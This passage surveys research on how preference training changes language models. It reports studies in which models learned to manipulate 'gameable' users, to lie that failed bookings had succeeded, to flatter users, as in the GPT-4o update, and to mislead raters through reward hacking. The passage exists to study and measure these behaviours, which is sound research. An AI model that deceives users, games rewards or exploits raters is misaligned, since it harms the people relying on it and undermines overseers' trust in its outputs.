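A marginal effect can also look larger than it should. The developer of a released assistant has usually balanced many aims, such as chat quality, mathematics and safety. Further training on one of them can quickly raise its score while lowering the others. Matrenok and colleagues warn that reporting gains on a few benchmarks over models that have already had reinforcement learning gives "a biased view". They give the example of a researcher who trains Llama 3 8B Instruct on a narrow chat dataset and reports a higher score on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2 without showing where the model got worse.

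*SimPO* included this kind of training in its experiments and reported the other scores. The table shows results for Llama 3 8B from both starting points. AlpacaEval 2 measures the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, adjusted for length, and GSM8K is a set of school math problems.

| Starting model | Test | Before | After DPO | After SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT checkpoint made by the researchers | AlpacaEval 2 | 6.2% | 18.2% | 22.0% |
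| | GSM8K | 46.3% | 38.7% | 31.5% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | AlpacaEval 2 | 26.0% | 40.3% | 44.7% |
| | GSM8K | 68.7% | 49.8% | 50.7% |

SimPO training raised the assistant's chat score by 18.7 points and lowered its mathematics score by 18.0. The average over six standard benchmarks, including the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, fell only from 66.9 to 65.3, partly because the TruthfulQA score rose by 9 points. In a repeat of the experiment that used a stronger reward model to choose the training pairs, the chat score reached 53.7 percent, but the GSM8K score was still 13 points below the assistant's original score.

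The chat gain was larger from the assistant than from the SFT checkpoint in percentage points (18.7 compared with 15.8) but smaller in log-odds (0.83 compared with 1.45). Neither comparison isolates the effect of the starting model, because the training data also differed. The assistant learned from pairs of answers it generated itself, while the SFT checkpoint learned from an existing dataset.

The mathematics score also fell by 14.8 points when SimPO started from the SFT checkpoint. Narrow training can therefore damage other skills from either starting point, so researchers need a broad set of tests in both cases. Matrenok and colleagues started from models they classed as SFT-only, including Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2, one of the assistants whose training history the *SimPO* researchers had been unable to establish.

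The same problem affects studies of exploitation. Suppose a developer rewarded an assistant for both approval and accuracy, and the assistant gets raters to accept 45 percent of its wrong answers. Researchers then train it on approval alone, and the rate rises to 70 percent. The 25-point rise is a real effect of their training, but it may come partly from undoing the developer's accuracy training. It also doesn't measure how much exploitation the developer's mixture of rewards produced.

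### Training an assistant on user feedback

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started from a released, safety-trained assistant because they wanted to know what would happen if a company trained such a model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from its own users, which companies can collect for free. They studied the case where some users, whom they called "gameable", reward harmful answers.

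The starting model was Llama 3 8B Instruct. Other language models played the users, and in most settings the simulated user was a copy of Llama 3 8B Instruct itself. The researchers created four settings:

- In therapy conversations, a user wanted support for a harmful habit such as gambling.
- In booking conversations, the assistant's booking tool failed, and the user couldn't see the error.
- In advice conversations, a user was unsure whether to try something risky.
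- In political conversations, a user asked a question that revealed their views.

In each round of training, the assistant held 160 conversations per environment, and the simulated users rated its messages from 1 to 10. The highest-rated sixteenth counted as thumbs up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs down. The researchers then trained the model on these labels with KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimization) and began the next round with the new model. KTO is a relative of DPO that learns from single answers labelled good or bad. The researchers varied who gave the feedback and which safeguards they used.

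| Version of the experiment | What happened |
|---|---|
| All users gameable | Harmful behavior emerged within a few rounds, such as encouraging drug use or lying that a booking had succeeded |
| 2 percent of therapy users gameable | The model encouraged harmful habits in those users and treated the others appropriately |
| Up to 75 percent of training examples from public safety datasets | Harmful behavior fell only slightly |
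| GPT-4o-mini removed conversations it judged harmful | Harm often fell, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about bookings and steered users away from making them |

Apart from some of the advice conversations, the starting model's behavior was almost entirely acceptable, so most of the harmful behavior after training was new. The researchers found the same pattern when they started from three Gemma 2 assistants with 2 to 27 billion parameters.

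One objection is that any further fine-tuning might have weakened Meta's safety training. Williams and colleagues cite Qi and colleagues (2023), who found that fine-tuning can do this even when nobody intends it. The experiment in which only 2 percent of users were gameable is good evidence against this as the main cause, because the model still treated the other 98 percent appropriately. In a harder version, both groups sent the same opening messages, so the model could distinguish them only during the conversation. It was harmful in 75 percent of conversations with gameable users and 20 percent of those with the others.

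The political conversations are harder to interpret. The assistant already tended to agree with users before the new training, and afterwards it agreed even with extreme views. The simulated feedback accounts for the increase, but the earlier agreement could have come from pretraining, SFT or Meta's own preference training, and a study that starts from the assistant cannot separate these sources.

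Standard tests would have missed most of the change. Williams and colleagues ran two sycophancy benchmarks and a toxicity benchmark on the models before and after training, and the scores often didn't change. The model trained with 2 percent gameable users scored no differently from the starting model. Models trained with added safety data scored better on the benchmarks, even though they were about as harmful in the therapy conversations. A marginal effect near zero on a general benchmark is therefore weak evidence that training did no harm, particularly if the harm is aimed at a few users.

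This experiment tests whether exploitable feedback can make a well-behaved assistant manipulative. It doesn't estimate how often this happens in practice, because the simulated users were designed to reward harmful answers and the booking tool was set to fail every time. It also doesn't show what ordinary preference training does to a model that has had none.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

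Six months later, OpenAI had a similar problem with real users. On April 25, 2025, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The "before" model was the version of GPT-4o already in use. It was a heavily trained assistant, as OpenAI had released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness since May 2024. Among other changes, the April update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users.

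Before releasing the new version, OpenAI ran automated evaluations of its mathematics, coding, chat quality and personality. OpenAI's safety tests mainly covered direct harm by malicious users. Expert staff talked to the model to judge how it behaved. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a small share of users received the new version, and compared thumbs ratings, preferences between side-by-side answers and patterns of use.

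The automated evaluations generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well. It later called this decision "the wrong call".

The A/B test counted thumbs ratings, and the update had trained the model partly on thumbs ratings. If the model had learned to earn approval by agreeing with people, the test would have recorded that as an improvement. OpenAI compared the new version with a suitable reference model for a release decision, but it did not separately measure whether the answers deserved approval.

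OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It returned users to the previous version, which it described as more balanced. The rollback reversed the update's effect, but the previous version may have been sycophantic too. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the company published no sycophancy rates for either version.

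The comparison with the previous version also can't show how much of the change in behavior came from users' thumbs ratings, because the update included changes to memory and fresher data as well. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. To measure the effect of the ratings, OpenAI would need to train an otherwise identical version of the update without them and test both versions directly for sycophancy.

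## Training both models for one task

Researchers who train both models themselves can change one thing at a time. Wen and colleagues did this in their study of whether RLHF teaches models to mislead raters. They fine-tuned a base model on a single task, used the resulting SFT checkpoint as the "before" model, and ran PPO on it to produce each "after" model. PPO was the only training stage between them.

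### Two tasks and three rewards

The first task uses QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. Several readers with no time limit had determined the right answers. Wen and colleagues kept two options for each question, the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. The model picks an option and writes an argument for it. The second task uses APPS, a set of programming problems with an average of 34 hidden tests each. A program counts as correct only if it passes all of them.

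For the questions, the SFT checkpoint was Llama 2 7B trained on 531 example answers with arguments. For the programs, it was DeepSeek-Coder 7B trained on 2,148 reference solutions. Both base models date from 2023 and are small by current standards. The team then ran PPO under three rewards:

- A task-specific reward model learned from people's verdicts on answers with arguments, which an earlier study had collected without a time limit.
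- A general reward model learned from 38,716 votes cast on Chatbot Arena.
- A two-test reward gave a program one point if it passed the two simplest hidden tests and nothing otherwise.

The two-test reward is an automatic check, like those in RLVR, and uses no preference data, but it is as lenient as a hurried rater. The team designed it to imitate raters in a pilot study, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each program. Its correlation with raters' verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between two raters and higher than the 0.49 for the full set of hidden tests.

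Thirty-five experienced readers judged the answers to the questions, and 10 computing students judged the programs. Wen and colleagues had dropped 20 other candidates after a training round, including some who simply agreed with the model, so the remaining raters were probably harder to fool than typical paid annotators. They rated their confidence in each answer on a five-step scale. Only confidence above 50 percent counted as acceptance, and "unsure" counted as rejection.

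### Where the extra approval came from

In all three experiments, approval rose while correctness barely changed. The error rate below is the share of all verdicts that were wrong in either direction. The false-positive rate covers only questions both models got wrong.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific | +6.0 | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
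| Questions, general | +9.4 | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programs, two tests | +14.3 | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

After training with the task-specific reward, raters were wrong 58.5 percent of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin.

These figures also reveal how much of the extra approval went to wrong answers. Approval is the share of right answers accepted plus the share of wrong answers accepted. The error rate is the share of right answers rejected plus the share of wrong answers accepted. Adding the two counts the accepted wrong answers twice and every right answer once, so

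wrong answers accepted = (approval + error rate − correctness) / 2

with every term a share of all answers. If correctness stayed the same, the change in wrong answers accepted is half the sum of the changes in approval and error rate.

| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Total change in approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific | +10.8 | −4.8 | +6.0 |
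| Questions, general | +8.4 | +1.0 | +9.4 |
| Programs, two tests | +14.4 | −0.1 | +14.3 |

Nearly all of the gain came from wrong answers. With the task-specific reward, raters accepted fewer right answers than before. If correctness did rise, each point of increase would move half a point from the first column to the second, so a small improvement wouldn't change the pattern.

The sample is fairly small. For each comparison, Wen and colleagues chose 100 questions that both models got right, 100 that both got wrong, and 50 on which they differed. Each false-positive rate is therefore based on about 100 questions. If every verdict is independent, the 95 percent margin of error is roughly 13 points for the change in that rate and 9 points for the change in approval. All three rises in the false-positive rate exceed this margin, but the 6.0-point gain in approval could be due to chance. The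 same SFT checkpoint also scored 41.0 percent in one row and 46.7 in another, probably because the questions that both models got wrong were different. These margins cover only the choice of questions and raters, and estimating the variation due to training would require repeated runs with different seeds.

### Why a second run isolates more than the "before" model

The comparison with the SFT checkpoint measures everything that PPO changed. Some of this has nothing to do with flaws in the reward. Almost any reinforcement learning on a task will teach a model to finish its answers and keep to the expected form. Let g be the change that any such run would bring, and f the change that comes from errors in the reward. A researcher can then train a second model from the same SFT checkpoint, with the same prompts, algorithm and amount of training, under a reward without those errors:

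flawed run − before = g + f

sound run − before = g

flawed run − sound run = f

The "before" model gives only g + f. The second run removes g, but only if g is the same in both runs.

Wen and colleagues trained such models with the true reward, which they could compute because both tasks have gold labels. The models earned a reward only for choosing the right option or passing every hidden test. Raters then judged 160 of the original 250 questions. Correctness rose, while approval rose slightly or fell. The false-positive rate rose much less than it had under the imperfect rewards. Wen and colleagues conclude that flaws in the reward had led the models to exploit raters' weaknesses.

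The inference is stronger for programming than for the questions. Both programming rewards run tests on the finished program and differ only in how many it must pass. On the questions, the true reward depends only on the chosen option, so it gives the model no reason to write better arguments. The arguments from that run stayed unconvincing, and raters often chose "unsure", which counted as a rejection. The imperfect reward also favored better writing, so the two runs don't share the same g. A closer match would reward good arguments only when they support the right option.

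Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many studies of human-like misbehaviour in AI lack this kind of control. They separate evidence of what a model does, what effects its behaviour has (such as misleading people) and why the behaviour happens. To support a claim about causes, they argue, researchers need to change the suspected cause and test other explanations. Wen and colleagues' human ratings are evidence about effects on people, and the true-reward run is their main evidence about the cause.

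Gupta and colleagues also show why a plain before-and-after comparison can mislead. Earlier studies found that training a model on narrow harmful data makes it misbehave in unrelated conversations. When Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on harmless but odd text, such as unpopular aesthetic preferences, their automated judge marked 4.5 to 5.9 percent of the coherent answers as misaligned. A researcher who fine-tuned a model on harmful data and compared it only with the untuned version would have attributed that share to the harmful data.

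### Two runs that differ in when the judge gives feedback

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a better-matched pair of models in *RLHS*. A chatbot advised shoppers about products whose features only the chatbot could see. A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the customer and chose between conversations. In one run it chose straight after the conversation, as in ordinary RLHF. In the other it first saw a simulated outcome, such as whether the television it had bought had the required resolution.

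For the human study, Liang and colleagues used DPO to train two versions of Llama 3 8B, one on each kind of feedback, and 200 people each shopped with one of them. Purchase value is 0 if the person bought nothing, −1 if the product lacked a required feature, and up to 1, depending on price, if the product was suitable.

| Measure | Immediate feedback | Feedback after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
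| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Purchase value | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two chatbots about equally at first, but those who used the version trained on immediate feedback ended up worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. Both versions were trained to please a judge, so a general improvement in style can't easily explain the gap in outcomes.

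This human study didn't include the starting model, so readers can't tell from the ratings how far either version moved from it. Liang and colleagues did include it in automated tests. On a sycophancy score where lower is better, the starting model got 0.685, the immediate-feedback version 0.700 and the hindsight version 0.667. Immediate feedback looks slightly harmful compared with the starting model, a difference of 0.015, and about twice as harmful compared with the hindsight version, a difference of 0.033, because hindsight feedback lowered the score. Comparing the two trained versions therefore measures the effect of one kind of feedback relative to the other, and a study also needs the "before" model to show which of them changed the behaviour.

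### The critique of Wen and colleagues' training set-up

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll had planned to extend Wen and colleagues' work, but noticed odd behaviour when they reran it. In December 2025 they published their analysis of the code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*

The released SFT checkpoint for the question task chose option B 88.5 percent of the time. After PPO, the models in the rerun gave the same letter in about 98 percent of answers. With two options, a model that always gives one letter will be right about half the time, regardless of the story. Wen and colleagues' models were roughly that accurate, at about 52 percent before training and 50 percent after.

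The likely reason was that the training code cut the stories to 482 tokens, about a tenth of their average length. Llama 2's 4,096-token limit made some cutting unavoidable, but the model could have taken about 8.5 times as much text. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether each shortened story still contained enough information to answer its question. The answer was no for 88.6 percent of the training examples and 86.4 percent of the validation examples.

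The reward models had even less information, because their input contained the question, the options and the model's answer, but not the story. Without the story, a sound argument for the right option and an invented argument for the wrong one can look equally good. The task-specific reward model had learned from the verdicts of raters who couldn't read the whole story either, but those raters had a tool that marked which quotations were genuine, and in some versions they saw arguments from both sides.

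Chandna and colleagues argue that the set-up gave the model no way to earn more reward by being right, so it could only become more persuasive. They consider these faults bugs that any developer would fix. They also found less severe problems in the programming task. Its set-up cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens, which may have rewarded dense, hard-to-read code.

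If the true-reward run also used the shortened stories, only about one question in eight was answerable from the text. A model that had been guessing on those questions could gain at most about 7 points of correctness by learning to answer them all. Any larger gain would have to come from other clues, such as the wording of the options.

### The corrected rerun and what it leaves open

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the general reward model. They gave the full story to both the model in training and the reward model, and replaced Llama 2 7B with Llama 3.1 8B to fit the longer text. They also asked the model to reason before choosing an option and rewrote the reward model's prompt. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, and the reward rose too.

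To find out how much the missing text mattered, they shortened the stories again and hid them from the reward model, but kept their other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, and the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return.

| Version | Stories | Model | Accuracy | Reward up while accuracy fell? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original set-up | Shortened | Llama 2 7B | 52% to about 50% | Yes |
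| Corrected rerun | Full | Llama 3.1 8B | 49% to 72% | No |
| Rerun with shortened stories | Shortened | Llama 3.1 8B | Near chance | No |

The difference between the last two rows is good evidence that access to the story determined whether the model could learn to answer correctly. It doesn't support the critics' stronger claim that the missing text was entirely responsible for the reward hacking. Restoring those faults did not bring the hacking back, so the change of model or prompts must also have mattered. Chandna and colleagues didn't test these separately. Each run took eight high-end graphics processors about three days, and they had a small academic budget. They point out that the original result seems fragile either way.

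Their test for hacking would also miss some exploitation, because a model whose accuracy stays at chance could still learn to write more convincing arguments. Only human raters could detect that, and the rerun had none. The corrected model was wrong on 28 percent of questions, and nobody knows how often people would accept those errors. If people accepted 70 percent of the wrong answers from either model, the corrected model would mislead them on about 20 questions in 100, compared with 35 for a model that is right half the time, even though its wrong answers would be just as persuasive.

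The rerun also covers only one of the three experiments. Chandna and colleagues expect the task-specific reward model to have the same problem, because its input also lacked the story. They are less sure about programming, where they would be somewhat surprised if the faults explained most of the effect.

Wen and colleagues defend the set-up as a deliberate model of flawed supervision in a reply that appears with the December 2025 post but not in the version on the ICLR 2026 site. They argue that real raters can't check a long article in a few minutes, so a reward model without the article imitates them. They did not tell the model to deceive people or explicitly reward deception. They add that shortened inputs are common in popular training software, and that companies with less computing power than the largest laboratories may face the same limits.

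The critics respond that the original paper never mentioned these choices. An appendix table does omit the passage from its list of the reward model's inputs. But it also omits the passage from the inputs of the model in training, which did receive a shortened version, so a reader could easily take the omission as shorthand.

Neither side disputes that raters accepted more wrong answers from the PPO models than from the SFT checkpoint, but they disagree about whether ordinary RLHF would produce the same result. The original paper presented its set-up as standard practice, and the unreported faults weaken that claim considerably, at least for the question task. Chandna and colleagues themselves accept that training on human feedback creates incentives to mislead people.

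### Better prose or learned deception

Even with perfect training code, the comparison with the SFT checkpoint would have a further weakness, because the checkpoint had learned to argue from only 531 examples and argued badly. In one case it began by defending option A and ended by defending option B, which the rater noticed. Both models invented quotations, but the SFT checkpoint's were sometimes nonsensical or supported the other option. After PPO, the model argued for one side throughout, and its invented evidence seemed relevant.

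Some of the rise in false positives may therefore come from the model no longer writing plainly incoherent arguments, which raters usually reject. Suppose that 40 of the SFT checkpoint's 100 wrong arguments were plainly incoherent, and that raters accepted 6 of those and 35 of the other 60 (58 percent), for a total of 41. If training only made every argument coherent, raters would accept about 58 in 100. The false-positive rate would rise by 17 points, although no coherent argument had become more convincing. That would leave only 7 of the 24 points that Wen and colleagues measured for the task-specific reward to be explained by anything else. The split between 40 and 60 is invented, and the real proportions are unknown.

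A wrong answer in clear prose misleads someone relying on it as much as a deceptive one does. The difference matters for identifying the cause, though, because more supervised fine-tuning could have had the same effect without any human judgments.

The programming results are harder to explain this way. In one example, both models' programs were wrong. The SFT checkpoint's program passed 58.3 percent of the hidden tests, and its clearly separated function let the rater find the mistake. The PPO model's program passed only 26.8 percent, but it passed every test that the rater wrote, and the rater accepted it. More generally, the PPO model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated logic than the SFT checkpoint's. Raters spent slightly longer on them, 558 seconds on average compared with 540, and still judged them less accurately.

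Better writing can't explain a program that was harder to read and failed more tests, but the reward offers a simpler explanation than deception. The team had modelled the reward on raters' habits, so it rewarded passing easy tests like the ones raters wrote. A model could learn to handle the easy cases and neglect the rest without learning anything about people. This is still exploitation, but the model needn't have learned to hide its mistakes. The limit on program length may also have contributed to the dense code.

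A weak "before" model can also exaggerate the gains from preference training. In the corrected rerun, the SFT checkpoint scored 49 percent even with the full story, which is no better than guessing. GPT-4o got at least 92 percent of the same questions right when given the full text, so the questions were answerable. Chandna and colleagues attribute the low starting score mostly to limited effort on SFT. Some of the later gain may have come from learning the format, because early in training more answers reached the length limit before naming an option. A well-trained SFT checkpoint might have scored much higher, and PPO's 23-point gain would then have been smaller.

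### What a stronger "before" model would show

A stronger reference model for the question task would read the whole story and train on enough examples to argue consistently. Researchers would then run the same PPO training from that model and compare false-positive rates. If the stronger model's wrong arguments already persuaded raters about 60 percent of the time, most of the published increase would be due to a poor starting point. If they persuaded raters only 40 percent of the time and PPO still raised the rate to 65 percent, better prose would be unlikely to explain the increase.

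Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) come fairly close to this on the same dataset in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They started from a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct that could process the full stories, fine-tuned it on debates by people and by GPT-4, then used a form of DPO to train it to persuade a judge. In "consultancy", which they describe as a worst case of RLHF, a single model argues for an option that the researchers assign, which is wrong half the time.

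Assigning the option removes one complication, because training can't change how often the model's answer is right. The judge's accuracy then depends on two acceptance rates:

judge's accuracy = (right options accepted + wrong options rejected) / 2

Suppose a judge accepts 60 percent of a model's arguments for right options and 40 percent of its arguments for wrong ones, and the model argues for each equally often. If training raises these rates to 75 and 55 percent, the model becomes more persuasive, winning 65 percent of the time instead of 50. It doesn't become more informative, because the judge is still right 60 percent of the time.

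Arnesen and colleagues found no positive relationship between a consultant's skill at winning and the judge's accuracy, but when they trained models to debate an opponent, the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. The consultancy result suggests that training for approval doesn't necessarily improve a judge's verdicts, even when the model starts out coherent and has access to the full story. The consultancy setup differs from ordinary RLHF, though, because the model had instructions to defend an option whether or not it was true, and the judge was a fine-tuned GPT-4 Turbo that could read only the passages quoted to it.

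The judge can also distort the "before" figure. When GPT-4 Turbo was the judge and had not been fine-tuned, it sided with the consultant 72 percent of the time before any consultancy training. Approval could then have risen by at most 28 percentage points, so a real increase in persuasiveness might have looked small. Arnesen and colleagues trained the judge on human verdicts to correct this. Researchers using human raters can check for the same problem by measuring how often the raters accept the "before" model's wrong answers.

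The most informative design would train a weak and a strong SFT checkpoint and run PPO from each under two rewards. One reward model would judge arguments without the story, and the other would also be given the story and verified quotations. The false-positive rates below are invented.

| Starting model | Before | Reward without the story | Reward with the story | Rise over the "before" model | Gap between the two runs |
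|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak SFT checkpoint | 41% | 65% | 52% | +24 | +13 |
| Strong SFT checkpoint | 54% | 67% | 55% | +13 | +12 |

In this example, the rise over the "before" model depends heavily on how well that model already argues. The gap between the two runs is nearly the same in both rows, because both rewards teach a weak model to write coherently and the subtraction removes that gain. If the gap also shrank when the starting model was strong, flawed rewards would be doing most of their damage to models that had little else to learn. Best-of-n sampling from the strong checkpoint could be added as another arm with little extra work.

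Stronger models make fewer mistakes, so this design needs more questions for them. If every model were right 72 percent of the time, finding 100 questions that they all got wrong would take at least 357 questions, even if they all missed the same ones. In practice their mistakes would only partly overlap, so the study would need considerably more.

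## Best-of-n sampling with the same reward model

Best-of-n sampling uses the same reward model as preference training but does not change the SFT checkpoint's weights. Researchers can compare it with the SFT checkpoint and the trained model to estimate how much of the trained model's behaviour the reward alone would produce.

### The procedure and what it holds fixed

For each test question, the researchers:

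1. draw n answers independently from the SFT checkpoint, with the same prompt and sampling settings as for the other models;
2. score each answer with the reward model that preference training used;
3. keep the highest-scoring answer and discard the rest;
4. mix the kept answers with those of the SFT checkpoint and the trained model, and have raters judge them all blind.

Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from the SFT checkpoint and returns the one the reward model scores highest, so n = 1 is ordinary sampling. If raters accept more wrong answers at n = 16 than at n = 1, the reward model's selection caused the increase, because nothing else differs. An effect that appears only in the preference-trained model comes from the change in weights.

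Suppose raters accept 40 percent of the SFT checkpoint's wrong answers, 52 percent of those from best-of-16 and 65 percent of those from a PPO model. Selection on the reward then accounts for 12 points of the 25-point increase, and training accounts for the other 13. But this split depends on n. Best-of-64 selects more strongly and might reach 58 percent, which would leave only 7 points for training. The remainder measures the effect of changing the weights only if best-of-n and training have optimized the reward to about the same degree, which is difficult to arrange.

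Best-of-n applies the reward model to the test questions themselves, whereas a trained model learned from its scores on training questions and has to generalize. Best-of-n can therefore exploit a scoring error on a single test question, an error the trained model may never have had the chance to learn.

Researchers need the reward model for this, and companies often keep theirs private. DPO doesn't use a reward model, but a DPO-trained model implies a reward, as an earlier section explained, so researchers can rank the SFT checkpoint's answers by how much more likely each one is under the trained model than under the reference policy.

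### The win rate and the KL divergence

Two formulas describe how far best-of-n moves from the SFT checkpoint. Both assume that no two answers get the same score.

The first gives the win rate when the reward model is the judge. Draw n + 1 answers from the SFT checkpoint, give n of them to best-of-n and leave one for the SFT checkpoint. Each of the n + 1 answers is equally likely to be the best. The SFT checkpoint wins only if its single answer is the best, which happens with probability 1/(n + 1), so

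win rate of best-of-n = n / (n + 1)

For the KL divergence, let u be the share of the SFT checkpoint's answers that score below a given answer. For a single random answer, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. All n answers fall below a given u with probability uⁿ, so the highest of them has density n × uⁿ⁻¹. This is also the ratio of an answer's probability under best-of-n to its probability under the SFT checkpoint. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio over the selected answers:

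KL = log n + (n − 1) × (average of log u)

For a single random answer, −log u follows an exponential distribution with mean 1. The highest-scoring of n answers has the smallest value of −log u, and the smallest of n such values averages 1/n. The average of log u is therefore −1/n, and

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

| n | KL divergence (nats) | Win rate under the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
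| 16 | 1.84 | 0.94 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 0.985 |

When the same reward model selects the answers and scores them, the win rates depend only on n, so they would be the same for any reward model, including one that assigned scores at random. With random scores, best-of-16 would beat the SFT checkpoint 94 percent of the time by the reward model's scores, while people would prefer its answers half the time. Judging whether the selected answers are better requires human ratings or gold labels.

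The ratio n × uⁿ⁻¹ is never larger than n, so best-of-n can't make any answer more than n times as likely. If the SFT checkpoint invents a test result in one answer out of 10,000, best-of-64 will do so in at most 0.64 percent of answers, however highly the reward model scores invented results. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each update starts from the model the previous update produced, so a rare behavior can become common over many updates.

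### When the same answer comes up twice

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the KL formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is only an upper bound, and that n/(n + 1) is an upper bound on the win rate. Both formulas give values that are too high when a model is likely to give the same answer more than once, because the repeated answers tie.

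In the simplest example, a model has two possible answers, each with probability one half, and the reward model scores the second higher. Best-of-n returns the first answer only if all n draws produce it, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. As n grows, the probability of the second answer approaches 1, twice its original value, so the KL divergence from the SFT checkpoint approaches log 2, or 0.69 nats. The SFT checkpoint gives the second answer half of the time, and these ties count as half a win, so the win rate of best-of-n against it approaches 0.75.

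At n = 4 the true KL divergence is 0.46 nats and the true win rate is 0.72, while the formulas give 0.64 and 0.80. By n = 16 the model's answers have practically stopped changing, but the KL formula keeps rising, from 1.84 nats at n = 16 to 3.17 at n = 64.

The formula is accurate for long answers. Beirami and colleagues show that if no answer has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ. With n = 64 and a most likely answer that appears once in a million draws, the error is at most about 0.008 nats. Written arguments and computer programs usually meet this condition, but short factual answers don't. When they asked a 9-billion-parameter Gemma assistant for the capital of France, the formula was well above the true value at n = 20. In a study where models answer with a single letter, the formula would greatly overstate how far best-of-n has moved from the original model. Beirami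 and colleagues offer a better estimate that uses the original model's probability for the selected answer.

### Choosing n to match a trained model

To compare best-of-n with a trained model fairly, researchers need to choose n so that both have optimized the reward by a similar amount. There are two common ways to do this.

Researchers can choose n by matching either the KL divergence or the reward. To match the KL divergence, they measure the trained model's divergence from the SFT checkpoint, set log n − (n − 1)/n equal to it, and solve for n. To match the reward, they score the trained model's answers to the test questions and choose the n at which the answers selected by best-of-n sampling have the same average score.

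Matching by reward and matching by KL can give very different values of n. Suppose the scores of the SFT checkpoint's answers follow a bell curve, and the trained model scores 2.3 standard deviations higher on average at a KL divergence of 10 nats. The best of 64 answers from the checkpoint also scores about 2.3 standard deviations above the checkpoint's average, so matching by reward gives n = 64. Matching by KL gives n = 60,000, and the best of 60,000 answers scores about 4.3 standard deviations above the average. Matching by KL would therefore compare the trained model with answers that score about 2 standard deviations higher than its own.

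The disagreement arises because training can change a model in ways that don't affect the reward model's score, such as its choice of synonyms, and each of these changes adds to the KL divergence. Best-of-n changes the probability of an answer only according to its score, so it gets close to the largest possible gain for a given KL divergence. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) prove in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* that when rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, no method can gain more than σ√(2 × KL). At 3.17 nats the limit is 2.5 standard deviations, and best-of-64 reaches about 93 percent of it.

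Matching by reward is usually the better choice for studies of exploitation, because it lets researchers test whether the trained model's wrong answers persuade raters more often than the wrong answers best-of-n selects at the same average score. But scores on individual questions can still differ when the averages match. A trained model may score moderately well on every question, while best-of-n scores very well on questions where the SFT checkpoint's answers vary and no better than before on the rest.

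Matching by KL soon becomes impractical as the KL grows. For large n the formula is close to log n − 1, so matching a trained model that is 10 nats away takes about e¹¹, or 60,000, answers to each question. A study with 200 questions would need 12 million answers, all scored by the reward model. Each additional nat multiplies the number of answers needed by 2.7.

There is a way to reduce this cost when the researchers want results at many values of n. *WebGPT* (2021), which describes a version of GPT-3 that searches the web and cites its sources, gives an estimator that reuses a single pool of N answers. The researchers sort the pool from the lowest score to the highest. The answer in position i is the best of a random group of n with probability

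C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Suppose the pool has four answers and the first three are right, but the highest-scoring one is wrong. Correctness is 75 percent for n = 1, 50 percent for n = 2, 25 percent for n = 3 and zero for n = 4. All four figures come from the same four answers. The method works well for gold labels that a program can check. To use it for false-positive rates, people would have to rate every wrong answer in the pool, so a study with human raters will probably cover only a few values of n.

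### How true reward rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, compared best-of-n with reinforcement learning under the same reward models. Human ratings at every step would have cost too much, so they used the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model instead and called these the "gold" reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90 percent of them. Starting from GPT-3 models that had been through SFT, they then optimized against the smaller reward models and tracked the gold reward.

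Under both methods the gold reward rose at first and later fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gold reward, measured relative to the SFT checkpoint:

best-of-n: d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d)

Here α describes the initial gain and β the decline, and both depend on the method and the reward model. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, then tested it successfully up to 60,000.

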